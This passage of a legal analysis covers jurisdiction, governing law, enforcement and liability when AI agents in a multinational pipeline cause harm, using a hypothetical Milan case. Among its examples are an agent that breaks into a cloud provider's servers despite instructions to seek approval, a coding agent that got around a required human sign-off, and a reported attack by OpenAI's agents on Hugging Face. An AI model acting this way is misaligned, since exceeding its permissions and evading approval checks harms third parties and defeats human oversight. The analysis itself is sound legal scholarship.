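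The dissenting judge, Eric Miller, objected that the customers had not alleged facts showing that 3Commas knew they were in California. He wrote that most companies that do business online have a similar privacy policy, so relying on one could expose firms with no other connection to California to lawsuits there. His objection has some force, and the decision is not binding precedent.

Other courts are stricter. Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* describes a split between the Ninth Circuit and many other federal circuits. Eric Goldman's blog post *Another Confusing Internet Jurisdiction Opinion (This Time, from the 1st Circuit)* calls a First Circuit ruling "inscrutable". Even within the Ninth Circuit, federal courts in Arizona and Idaho dismissed product liability claims against a Chinese electric vehicle maker, according to Reed Smith, the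 law firm that defended it. The Arizona court found that the manufacturer had not deliberately done business in the state and that the claim didn't relate to its contacts there.

A firm that bills its users and sees where they connect from will find it hard to deny knowing where they are. But the Singapore firm's agent received its request from the orchestrator. The agent saw the address of an Irish company's server, and the request didn't have to include where the people affected lived.

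An American court can also decline a case it has the power to hear. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the families of Scottish passengers killed in a crash in Scotland sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller. The Supreme Court approved dismissing the case so that it could be heard in Scotland, even though Scottish law was less favourable to the families. It also held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. An Italian or Brazilian victim who sues an American model developer in the United States should expect the developer to rely on this case.

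### Which country's law applies

A court may have to apply another country's law. For torts, EU courts use *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II. Under Article 4, they normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences follow. If the victim and the defendant both live or have their main office in the same country, the court applies that country's law instead. It can depart from both rules if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. These rules can lead to the law of a country outside the EU, so an Italian judge may have to apply Brazilian law.

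In January 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a player's online gambling losses occurred where he habitually lived (*Online games of chance*, 2026). He lived in Austria and had gambled on the website of a Maltese company that had no Austrian licence. He sued two of its directors for his losses, and they argued that the damage had occurred in Malta, where he had paid money into an account. The Court placed the damage in Austria because the ban on unlicensed gambling protected him there, he had played from there, and an online game has no obvious physical location. Austrian law would therefore normally apply.

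The customers in the Milan case can make a similar argument. They live in Italy and used the file store from there, so an Italian court would probably place the damage in Italy even if the files were on a server in another country. But Rome II excludes claims for breach of privacy, so if they claimed for that instead of for the lost files, the judge would have to use Italy's own rules to find the governing law. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports consistent criticism of that exclusion.

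Rome II has a separate rule for damage caused by products in Article 5, part of its chapter on *Torts/Delicts*. Unless the victim and the defendant are from the same country, the court considers three countries in order and stops at the first one in which the product was marketed:

1. The country where the victim habitually lived when the damage occurred.
2. The country where someone acquired the product.
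3. The country where the damage occurred.

The law of the defendant's own country applies if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market the product, or one of the same type, in the country whose law would otherwise apply. Here too, the court can instead apply the law of another country if the case is manifestly more closely connected with it.

Commission staff found few practical problems with Article 5, but those cases mostly concerned ordinary goods. The article is harder to apply to an agent that another agent selects while running. The Irish firm sold its agent in Italy, so the first step leads to Italian law for the customers' claims against that firm. The Singapore firm may never have marketed its specialist agent in Italy. The second step might then lead to Irish law if the Irish firm acquired that agent in Ireland, even though nobody sold it in the usual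 sense and the customers had never heard of it. A judge could avoid this odd result by finding that the claim had a manifestly closer connection with Italy. Article 5 applies only if the agent counts as a product, which the next section discusses.

### Where a purely financial loss occurs

The Brazilian supplier's €2.4 million loss is harder to locate than fire damage to a warehouse because none of its property was physically damaged. The Milan company's system recorded the cancellations in Italy, the supplier received them in Brazil, and the money never arrived in the supplier's bank account.

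The Court of Justice has decided several such cases without producing a clear rule. In *Kronhofer* (2004), it held that an investor who lost money from an account in another country could not sue at home merely because he lived and kept most of his assets there. In *Kolassa* (2015), it let an investor sue at home, where he also had the bank account. In *Universal Music* (2016), a Czech lawyer's drafting mistake had greatly increased the price of some shares, and the Dutch buyer paid the resulting settlement from a Dutch account. The court held that the account's location was not enough by itself to let the buyer sue in the Netherlands.

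In *VEB* (2021), shareholders complained about misleading information from a listed company, and the court looked to the country where the company had to publish its reports. The Commission's 2025 report on Brussels I Recast concluded that national courts still can't be sure which factors count. An adviser to the court had suggested allowing claims for purely financial loss only in the courts of the place where the defendant acted. This would make it clearer to victims where they can sue, but not which law applies, because under Rome II that depends only on where the damage occurred.

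The supplier's loss seems to have occurred in Brazil, where it had prepared the goods and lost the sales, so the case for Brazil doesn't rest on a bank account alone. The defendants could still argue that the loss occurred in Milan as soon as the system accepted the cancellations. An Italian court would apply Brazilian law to the supplier's tort claims if it placed the loss in Brazil, and Italian law if it placed the loss in Milan.

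EAPIL's *European Commission's Report on Rome II Published* (2025) lists AI and financial market torts among the subjects of the Commission's review. The Commission concluded that the regulation "generally works well", but that cases with damage in many countries at once needed further study. If an agent cancels orders from suppliers in twenty countries, a judge could have to apply the law of each country.

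### Whether the judgment will produce money

Enforcement within the EU is fairly simple. The victims can take an Italian judgment to the authorities in Ireland without first asking an Irish court to approve it. This is true even if the defendant is from outside the EU and the Italian court relied on its own national rules to hear the case.

Freezing a firm's money before the firm can move it is harder. An Italian court can issue an urgent order without warning the firm. But under Brussels I Recast, other EU countries don't have to enforce that order unless the claimant serves it on the firm first, which gives the firm time to empty its accounts. A separate EU procedure allows a surprise freeze of bank accounts in cross-border cases, but only for claimants based in a participating EU country, so the customers could use it but the Brazilian supplier could not.

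#### The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention

The nearest thing to a worldwide system is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, under which countries agree to recognise and enforce one another's civil judgments. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) lists it as in force for the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. Kosovo ratified it on 30 November 2026 (HCCH, *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions*, 2026), but it won't take effect there for about a year. The United States signed in 2022 but hasn't ratified. China, Brazil, Singapore, India and Malaysia aren't on the list, so the Convention doesn't connect Italy with any of the non-EU countries in the Milan case.

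Stephens Scown's *The Hague 2019* notes that the Convention excludes insolvency, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and some competition claims, and that some judgments on other subjects do not qualify either. The second limit may be more serious for AI agents. If a firm is not based in the country that gave the judgment and has not accepted the jurisdiction of its courts, a tort judgment against the firm generally qualifies only under Article 5(1)(j). That provision covers only death, physical injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have occurred in the country that gave the judgment.

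Deleted files and cancelled orders are not tangible property, so even if Singapore joined, an Italian judgment against the Singapore firm would probably not qualify unless the firm had agreed to the court's jurisdiction or defended the case without objecting to it. More ratifications would help people harmed by a self-driving delivery robot much more than people harmed by an agent that works only on data.

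#### The United States, China and Singapore

State law mainly governs the enforcement of foreign judgments in the United States. Many states have adopted a uniform act under which their courts enforce final foreign money judgments unless the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction over the defendant or did not give it a fair hearing. Most don't require the foreign country to enforce American judgments in return.

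Chinese courts enforce a foreign judgment if there is a treaty or they find reciprocity between the two countries. China and Italy have had a treaty on civil judgments since the 1990s. The United States has no such treaty with China, but Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments on the basis of reciprocity since 2017. Enforcement in China would matter if the victims had a claim against the Chinese developer, whose money is presumably in China.

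Singapore's courts will enforce a final foreign money judgment under the common law if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or submitted to its courts. The Singapore firm has no office in Italy, so if it ignores an Italian lawsuit and loses, the victims cannot use that judgment to reach its money in Singapore. A victim who wants that money should sue in Singapore.

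### What a local representative adds

The EU AI Act requires some foreign firms to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 22 applies to providers of high-risk systems and Article 54 to providers of general-purpose models. The representative keeps the required documents and cooperates with regulators, including by answering their questions. Regulators can deal with the representative as well as the foreign firm, or instead of it. A model provider's representative must keep its copy of the technical documents for ten years.

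This gives a regulator an address for sending orders and a person to question. It doesn't automatically give a victim someone to sue, because neither article makes the representative pay for damage the provider causes or requires it to accept court papers in a private lawsuit. The victims can instead serve the Singapore firm through an official channel under the Hague Service Convention, which Singapore joined in 2023, although this takes longer than delivering a letter in Dublin.

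An English judge considered a similar role in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021). The claimant sued the British representative of an American company over the company's alleged breaches of the GDPR, and the judge ruled that the representative was not liable in the company's place. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, the representative of a foreign manufacturer can itself be liable for a defective product, so whether a representative has to pay depends on which law the victim can use.

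The requirement to appoint a representative also has gaps. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 22 along with other duties on high-risk systems. Article 54 already applies, but it exempts most free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. In the Milan case, the US developer would probably have a representative. The Chinese developer may be exempt, and the Singapore firm doesn't need one because its agent is unlikely to be high-risk.

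### When the deployer is a state

If a foreign government uses the agent, a court may dismiss a victim's claim before considering any evidence, because state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging another state's sovereign acts. Most countries, including China since 2024, do allow claims over a foreign state's commercial dealings. A ministry could therefore be sued if its agent cancelled an order for office chairs, while an intelligence service would have a much better claim to immunity if its agent deleted files while searching a foreign network.

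The courts where the harm occurred may be unable to hear the case. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. American law allows some claims against foreign states for torts in the United States, but the appeals court in Washington held that the whole tort has to occur there. Ethiopia had planned and directed the operation from abroad, so the court dismissed the case. A foreign state that runs an agent from its own territory could use the same defence.

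A private supplier doesn't necessarily share the immunity of its state customers. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, over attacks on WhatsApp users. The Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim to immunity in 2021, and in 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, although the judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million. The case suggests that victims of a state's AI agent should first consider suing the firms that built and ran it.

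Claimants would still need evidence, and governments can withhold secrets from a court. After the CIA abducted an imam from a street in Milan in 2003, Italian courts convicted several Italian intelligence officers for their part in it. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that state secrecy covered crucial evidence, and the convictions were overturned. A secrecy claim could make an agent's logs just as hard to use, even if they were complete.

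EU law adds less protection in military and national security cases than in commercial ones. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor uses them. The exclusion removes the Act's duties to keep logs and documents and to appoint a representative, but it leaves intact a victim's right to compensation under other laws. Rome II and Brussels I Recast exclude a state's liability for acts of state authority, and the 2019 Hague Convention excludes the activities of armed forces. Even a victim who wins a judgment usually can't seize embassies, military equipment or other property that serves a public function.

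### Where the victims in the Milan case should sue

None of the seven firms in the Milan case is a state, so both groups of victims can sue. The table compares their options.

| Country of the lawsuit | 300 customers, €600,000 | Supplier, €2.4 million | Where the judgment would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Power over the Milan, Irish and probably Singapore firms; mostly Italian law | Power over the same firms; sales law against the Milan company, probably Brazilian law against the others | Italy and Ireland; Singapore only if that firm submits to the court |
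| Brazil | No useful connection | Good case for power over the Milan company, doubtful for the others | Italy, under a treaty with Brazil; little prospect in Ireland or Singapore |
| United States | Power over the US developer, but it may persuade the court to send the case to Italy | The same, with Italy or Brazil as the alternative | The developer's American assets |

The customers have little reason to sue outside Italy. They can sue the Milan company there under their own contracts, and Italian law allows a collective action for similar individual claims, which matters because few people would hire a lawyer on their own to recover €2,000. Brussels I Recast lets them add the Irish firm as a defendant, and Italy's own statute probably lets them add the Singapore firm.

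The supplier could sue in Brazil or in Milan. A Brazilian court could hear its claim against the Milan company if the company had to pay for the goods in Brazil, and Italy and Brazil have a treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Suing in Brazil would save the supplier travel and translation costs, but it would probably need a second lawsuit against the Irish firm. In Milan it can sue all three firms together. The UN convention on international sales, which both countries have joined, governs its contract claim there unless the contracts exclude it.

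The United States offers wider access to documents, but the victims already have the decisive log. The Irish firm's contract with the US developer might place disputes between them in California. The majority in *3Commas* counted a similar contract against the Estonian firm, but some of the claimants in that case were the firm's Californian customers, whereas nobody in the Milan case suffered a loss in California.

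Both groups therefore sue the Milan, Irish and Singapore firms in Milan. The Singapore firm sends lawyers only to argue that the court has no power over it. They lose and withdraw, and the case continues without them. Under Singapore law, this limited appearance doesn't count as submitting to the court. A judgment against the Singapore firm would be enforceable against the money the Irish firm still owes it for services, €40,000 in this example, but not against its bank account in Singapore.

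## Establishing which firms are legally responsible

The court in Milan has three defendants and a log that traces the bad list to the specialist agent from Singapore. An agent has no legal personality and no money, so each victim needs a rule that makes a firm liable for what the agent did. A contract claim is easiest, but the supplier and the customers have contracts only with the Milan company. They must show carelessness or a defective product to hold the other firms liable.

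### Negligence

In common law countries, someone who sues a firm for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable firm would have been, and that this caused a foreseeable type of loss. Italian and Brazilian courts start from different rules but also look for fault, damage and a causal link.

IMDA's working group tested these elements on a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, whose terms say that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. She gives it access to a document that contains her contact and card details and is stored with a cloud provider, Z. She also tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She then instructs it to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into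 Z's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers later lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as high-impact but notes that Alice is asleep and the class might fill up.

#### Duty of care

The group agreed that carelessness by any firm behind the agent could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Singapore law also requires proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides, which was harder to establish. Company Y had no closer connection to Z than to any other business on the internet, so a duty to Z would be nearly a duty to everyone. Some members replied that a firm with control over where and how an agent works should consider whom the agent could harm, but they didn't settle how far such a duty would extend.

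The Brazilian supplier has a better argument than Z, because its orders were part of the task. A firm whose agent sorts a list of orders can foresee who will suffer if the list is wrong, and that group is limited. But the supplier lost only money, and English courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore's courts apply the same test of proximity and policy to every type of loss, so the supplier would have a better chance there.

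#### Breach

To work out what each party should have done, the group began with what each could control.

| Party | Precautions that might have been reasonable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal or harmful actions, disclose known weaknesses | It can't anticipate every use |
| Tooling provider | Possibly block websites known to be harmful | Its browser tool worked as intended |
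| System provider (Company Y) | Test how reliably the agent follows instructions, offer approval steps, disclose remaining risks | A general warning about unexpected actions identifies no particular risk |
| User (Alice) | Put precautions in the prompt, watch the agent at work | Constant watching would be a heavy burden |
| Cloud provider (Z) | Maintain industry-standard security, possibly keep agents out | It may not have known that agents were using its service |

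Members disagreed about how much the model developer should be responsible for. Some thought it should guard only against general risks, such as invented facts or leaked data, and leave the risks of each use to the firms closer to that use. Others thought the developer had the most control over the agent's basic behaviour and should do more. The paper doesn't attribute these views to anyone, but employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the group.

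A reasonable firm probably has to do more than tell the model to ask for approval. The group heard about a coding agent that needed the head of engineering's permission to release a fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent got around the restriction and released the fix. An approval step is much safer if software outside the model enforces it. In the Milan case, the orchestrator cancelled orders and deleted files without any such step, and the Irish firm could have added one cheaply. The missing step is easier to prove than a fault in how someone trained a model.

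#### Causation

The claimant also has to show that the loss would not have happened if the firm had been careful. Alice could have written a stricter prompt, but her agent disregarded the one it had, so a stricter one might have made no difference. That argument relies on the agent's written reasoning, which is weak evidence of why it acted.

Some members thought it could be nearly impossible to pinpoint a mistake in the trained parts of a system, since nobody can say exactly how much data, or how varied, would have been enough. Others replied that problems of proof aren't unique to AI agents, and that courts could manage them by developing the law case by case and using existing rules on shared fault. The Milan victims mostly avoid this problem because their log shows the mistake, and they don't need to explain why it happened. They can point to two causes, since the loss would not have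 occurred if either the specialist agent had sorted the list correctly or the orchestrator had checked it. Neither firm can defend itself by pointing to the other's mistake, because a loss can have more than one legal cause.

#### Foreseeability

Courts generally require only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not the way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the claim succeeded. IMDA's group applied the same reasoning to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The firm using it might not foresee theft, but it would foresee that an agent trading with real money could cause financial loss.

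The distinction doesn't always help. The group thought the firms could argue that a break-in was too remote from booking a class. Some members answered that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so the firms had foreseen that something unexpected could happen. Taken literally, this would make the firms liable for any harm, and the group recognised that a court would still need a defined type of harm. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A firm that releases a general-purpose agent now will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have expected a break-in. The Milan case is simpler, because wrong deletions are an obvious risk of an agent with permission to delete files.

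### The disagreement over strict liability

If all the firms in Alice's case took reasonable care, a negligence claim would fail. The group therefore considered strict liability for a defined set of firms, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer. The victim could claim from any of them, and the firms would then divide the cost among themselves.

One possible precedent is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine and the reservoir's owner was liable despite not having been negligent. Some members thought this was a useful analogy for an agent that gets out of control. Others didn't want to class agents as dangerous things, particularly because the harm from an agent can spread much further than floodwater.

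Opponents also worried that users would become careless if someone else always paid, and that the rule would treat firms that invest in safety the same as those that don't. The first objection is weak when the victim is a third party. The Brazilian supplier can't influence how anyone in Milan uses an agent, so compensating the supplier won't make it careless. The second is only partly right, since a careful firm should have fewer accidents to pay for. The worry about open-ended liability seems stronger to small firms, because an agent that sells for a few euros a month could cause millions in losses.

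The group discussed several compromises, including a cap on the amount a firm could owe, a rule limited to high-risk uses or consumer cases, and a limit on how many steps from the harm a firm could be and still be liable. A one-step limit would suit a single agent but not a pipeline, where it might protect the Singapore firm merely because its mistake reached the victims through someone else's orchestrator.

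### England without a new statute

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on accidental harm from AI. It concluded that English law can largely deal with such harm without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

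The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between firms in a supply chain. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as saying that AI poses "no special difficulty" as the subject of a contract. Victims without a contract would mainly rely on negligence. The Taskforce thought that careless users would probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and that developers of narrow, task-specific applications would often owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose models would be less likely to be liable when someone else used the model in a way that was unforeseeable or poorly tested.

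Another of its conclusions, reported in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. In a pipeline, "developer" could mean the firm that trained the model or the firm that built the agent. To be consistent with the first conclusion, this one should usually apply to the system provider, which decides how much the agent may do on its own. On that reading, the Irish and Singapore firms would be much more exposed to liability in England than the American and Chinese developers.

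The Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, but software isn't an employee. The employer can still be liable if an employee uses an AI system carelessly.

A few organisations have duties that they can't pass on to a supplier. Mills & Reeve cite the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust, which would remain liable to a patient for a defective diagnostic tool even if the developer was at fault. These duties are the closest English law comes to making one organisation liable for a whole pipeline. They mainly protect vulnerable people, such as patients, and a commercial supplier would struggle to fit that description.

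The final statement also covers the "material contribution to damage" approach to causation, an addition listed in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*. This approach can help a victim when several causes combine and nobody can say how much harm each one did. The victim must still show that the particular firm's carelessness contributed, so the approach doesn't make up for a missing log.

English law has almost no strict liability for software. The Taskforce thought that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only if it is part of a physical product. The Act would cover a robot vacuum cleaner but not the agents in the Milan case. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing these rules and will take comments until 14 January 2027 (*Product liability*).

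The Taskforce and most of the Singapore group agree that existing principles can resolve many cases, but the Singapore group gave far more weight to the cost and difficulty of proving a case. Proof is the bigger problem for someone who has lost €2,000 of personal files, because the expert evidence would cost many times that amount. The supplier could afford an expert, but its claim would face the limits English law places on recovering purely financial loss.

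### The EU's new rules on defective products

Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that firms place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, and lawyers never agreed whether software counted as a product under it.

The new Directive expressly covers software, which under its recitals includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court also considers how the product might keep learning after release and how other products might foreseeably affect it. This test suits agents quite well, because their mistakes often come from how several components interact.

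#### Who counts as the manufacturer

A victim can claim against the manufacturer of the whole product and against the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. A component can be software or a digital service, and it can be outside the product if the product's manufacturer connected the two or agreed to the connection.

In the Milan case, the Irish firm is the manufacturer of the main agent. It is less clear whether the Irish firm must also answer for the Singapore firm's agent as a component. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible or by recommending a brand. The Irish firm could argue that it only used an open standard and had never heard of the specialist agent. The stronger argument is that the Irish firm arranged the connection, because its own orchestrator looked for that agent, chose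 it and passed it the task. No court has decided this yet. The customers can avoid the question by arguing that the orchestrator was itself defective, because it deleted files without any check.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that both stores and dispatches the product for its seller may be liable, but software seldom needs such a company. The Directive defines a representative broadly, as someone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks, so a representative appointed under the AI Act might qualify. People harmed by the US developer's model would then have a defendant in the EU. The Singapore firm has no representative, but the Irish firm might count as the importer of the Singapore firm's agent.

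Component manufacturers have a defence if the defect came from the larger product's design or from instructions its manufacturer gave them. A model developer could often use this defence by arguing that the system provider gave a general-purpose model too much freedom. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This may exclude the Chinese developer's model, depending on whether the developer released it as part of its business. Anyone who builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects, so the exclusion doesn't protect the Singapore firm.

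Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A firm's own ignorance is not enough. This defence would probably fail in the Milan case because agents are already known to misread instructions. It might work for a type of behaviour that no laboratory had ever seen.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. They would have saved the customers a good deal of trouble if the Singapore firm's log had been lost:

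1. The customers show that their claim is plausible. They had files in the store, the agent ran a task there, and the files are gone.
2. The court orders the Irish firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An agent that deletes files it had no instruction to delete is a good example.
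4. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Lost files are typical of an agent that deletes too much.

If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the customers to prove a defect or a causal link, they need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it. The Irish firm can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the Milan company's own staff deleted the files.

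The customers could therefore win against the Irish firm without learning which firm's agent misread the list. The Directive is less helpful for getting evidence from the other firms in the pipeline, because Article 9 applies only to defendants. A compute provider outside the lawsuit would not have to disclose anything under it.

#### Losses outside the Directive

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so the Brazilian supplier, a company, cannot. Its loss is also excluded because it is purely financial. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, along with the financial consequences of these. In the Milan case, the Directive covers €600,000 of the €3 million.

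Even the customers can't claim under the Directive for data they use for professional purposes, and the recitals extend this exclusion to data with mixed uses. If one of the 300 customers kept wedding photographs and business invoices in the store, she could claim only for the photographs. A customer who can restore everything from a backup for free may have no loss to claim. However, the Directive removed the old €500 threshold for property damage, which matters if an agent causes small losses to thousands of people.

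The Milan company isn't liable under the Directive merely for using the agent. The customers could try to argue that the company's file store is a software product and that the agent is one of its components, but their contracts give them a much simpler claim.

#### National laws and the withdrawn companion directive

Each member state must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At the end of 2025, many had only a draft, and Germany's government had only just approved its bill. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline cannot sue a firm under the Directive itself. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. Under *Francovich* (1991), victims may also be able to claim compensation from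 the state for its delay.

The Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. Companies as well as consumers could have used the withdrawn rules, which might have helped the Brazilian supplier prove its claim, but only if Italian law governed it.

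### The United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states, and the federal government has been reluctant to add to it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that act against their makers' wishes.

#### California's AB 316

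Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If California law applied to the Milan case, neither the Irish nor the Singapore firm could use that defence.

AB 316 prevents a firm from blaming the AI, but it doesn't create a new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect. It also preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Singapore firm could still argue that the Irish firm should have checked the list, and the Irish firm could argue that the Singapore firm should have got it right.

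#### Component parts

Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier of a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds a dangerous product with it. The supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the final product defective.

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to companies that made valves and pumps for warships. The Navy used this equipment with other manufacturers' asbestos parts, and a sailor later died of a disease caused by asbestos. The court held that the companies weren't liable, because their own products had not released the asbestos that harmed him and they had not contributed substantially to the harmful combination.

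A model's output largely determines an agent's next action, which a valve doesn't do for a ship. This weakens the argument a model developer would make that its model is like a valve, a general-purpose part that others can use well or badly. If the output is the problem, the victim can argue that the component itself is defective. Many developers also supply software for building agents and train their models specifically to use tools, which brings them closer to substantial participation. A developer that only published its model's parameters would have a better defence.

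American courts have begun to accept that an AI service can be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot's design go ahead. But product liability rules, too, generally exclude purely financial loss. California takes a similar approach in negligence. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover their lost income. The Brazilian supplier would face the same obstacle in California.

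#### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, the principal, under the principal's control. If an AI agent were an agent in this sense, the deployer might be liable for its wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's. IMDA's group considered this idea briefly, then concentrated on contract and tort. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

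A deployer can be held responsible for what its software says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

After a technical failure on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold Ethereum at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's highest court held that the trades were binding because the programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. One judge dissented because any reasonable trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. The majority's test works less well for an AI agent, whose programmer may never have contemplated the deal it makes. If courts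 extended this test to agents, companies would have a strong reason to reserve a contractual right to cancel deals their agents make.

Agency law may be more useful for the relationship between firms. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him. A federal judge in California let the claim proceed because employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which could make Workday itself their agent under anti-discrimination law. A system provider that takes over a customer's decisions might therefore share some of the customer's legal duties. Agency law helps less with the Singapore firm, because the Milan company didn't know it existed and had no control over it. A court would more naturally treat the Singapore firm as an independent business than as the Milan company's agent.

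#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which prohibits unreasonable interference with shared rights such as health and safety. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

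Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack. The case is three weeks old, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the state's theory is sound.

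Because California is suing for public nuisance, it doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to Hugging Face in particular. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer. California is therefore a promising place to bring such a claim. But the suit concerns one company's tests of its own models, so even if the state wins, the judgment will provide little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a developer and the businesses that use its models. Nor will it in itself compensate the victims of the attacks.

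Other cases use different legal theories. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In November, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private claimants under that law must show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice. This will be harder for advocacy groups than for a company whose servers an agent damaged.

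Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. The American rules lend this view considerable support. A developer that hosts a model for thousands of businesses can argue that it could not foresee a particular use, that its model was only a component, and that its contracts put the risk on its customers. The gap is smaller when a developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because there is no customer to blame.

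### Who is liable to the Milan victims

The Milan court has to apply several of these rules at once, assuming that the firms released their agents after 9 December 2026 and that Italy's law implementing the Directive is in force.

| Firm | To the 300 customers | To the Brazilian supplier |
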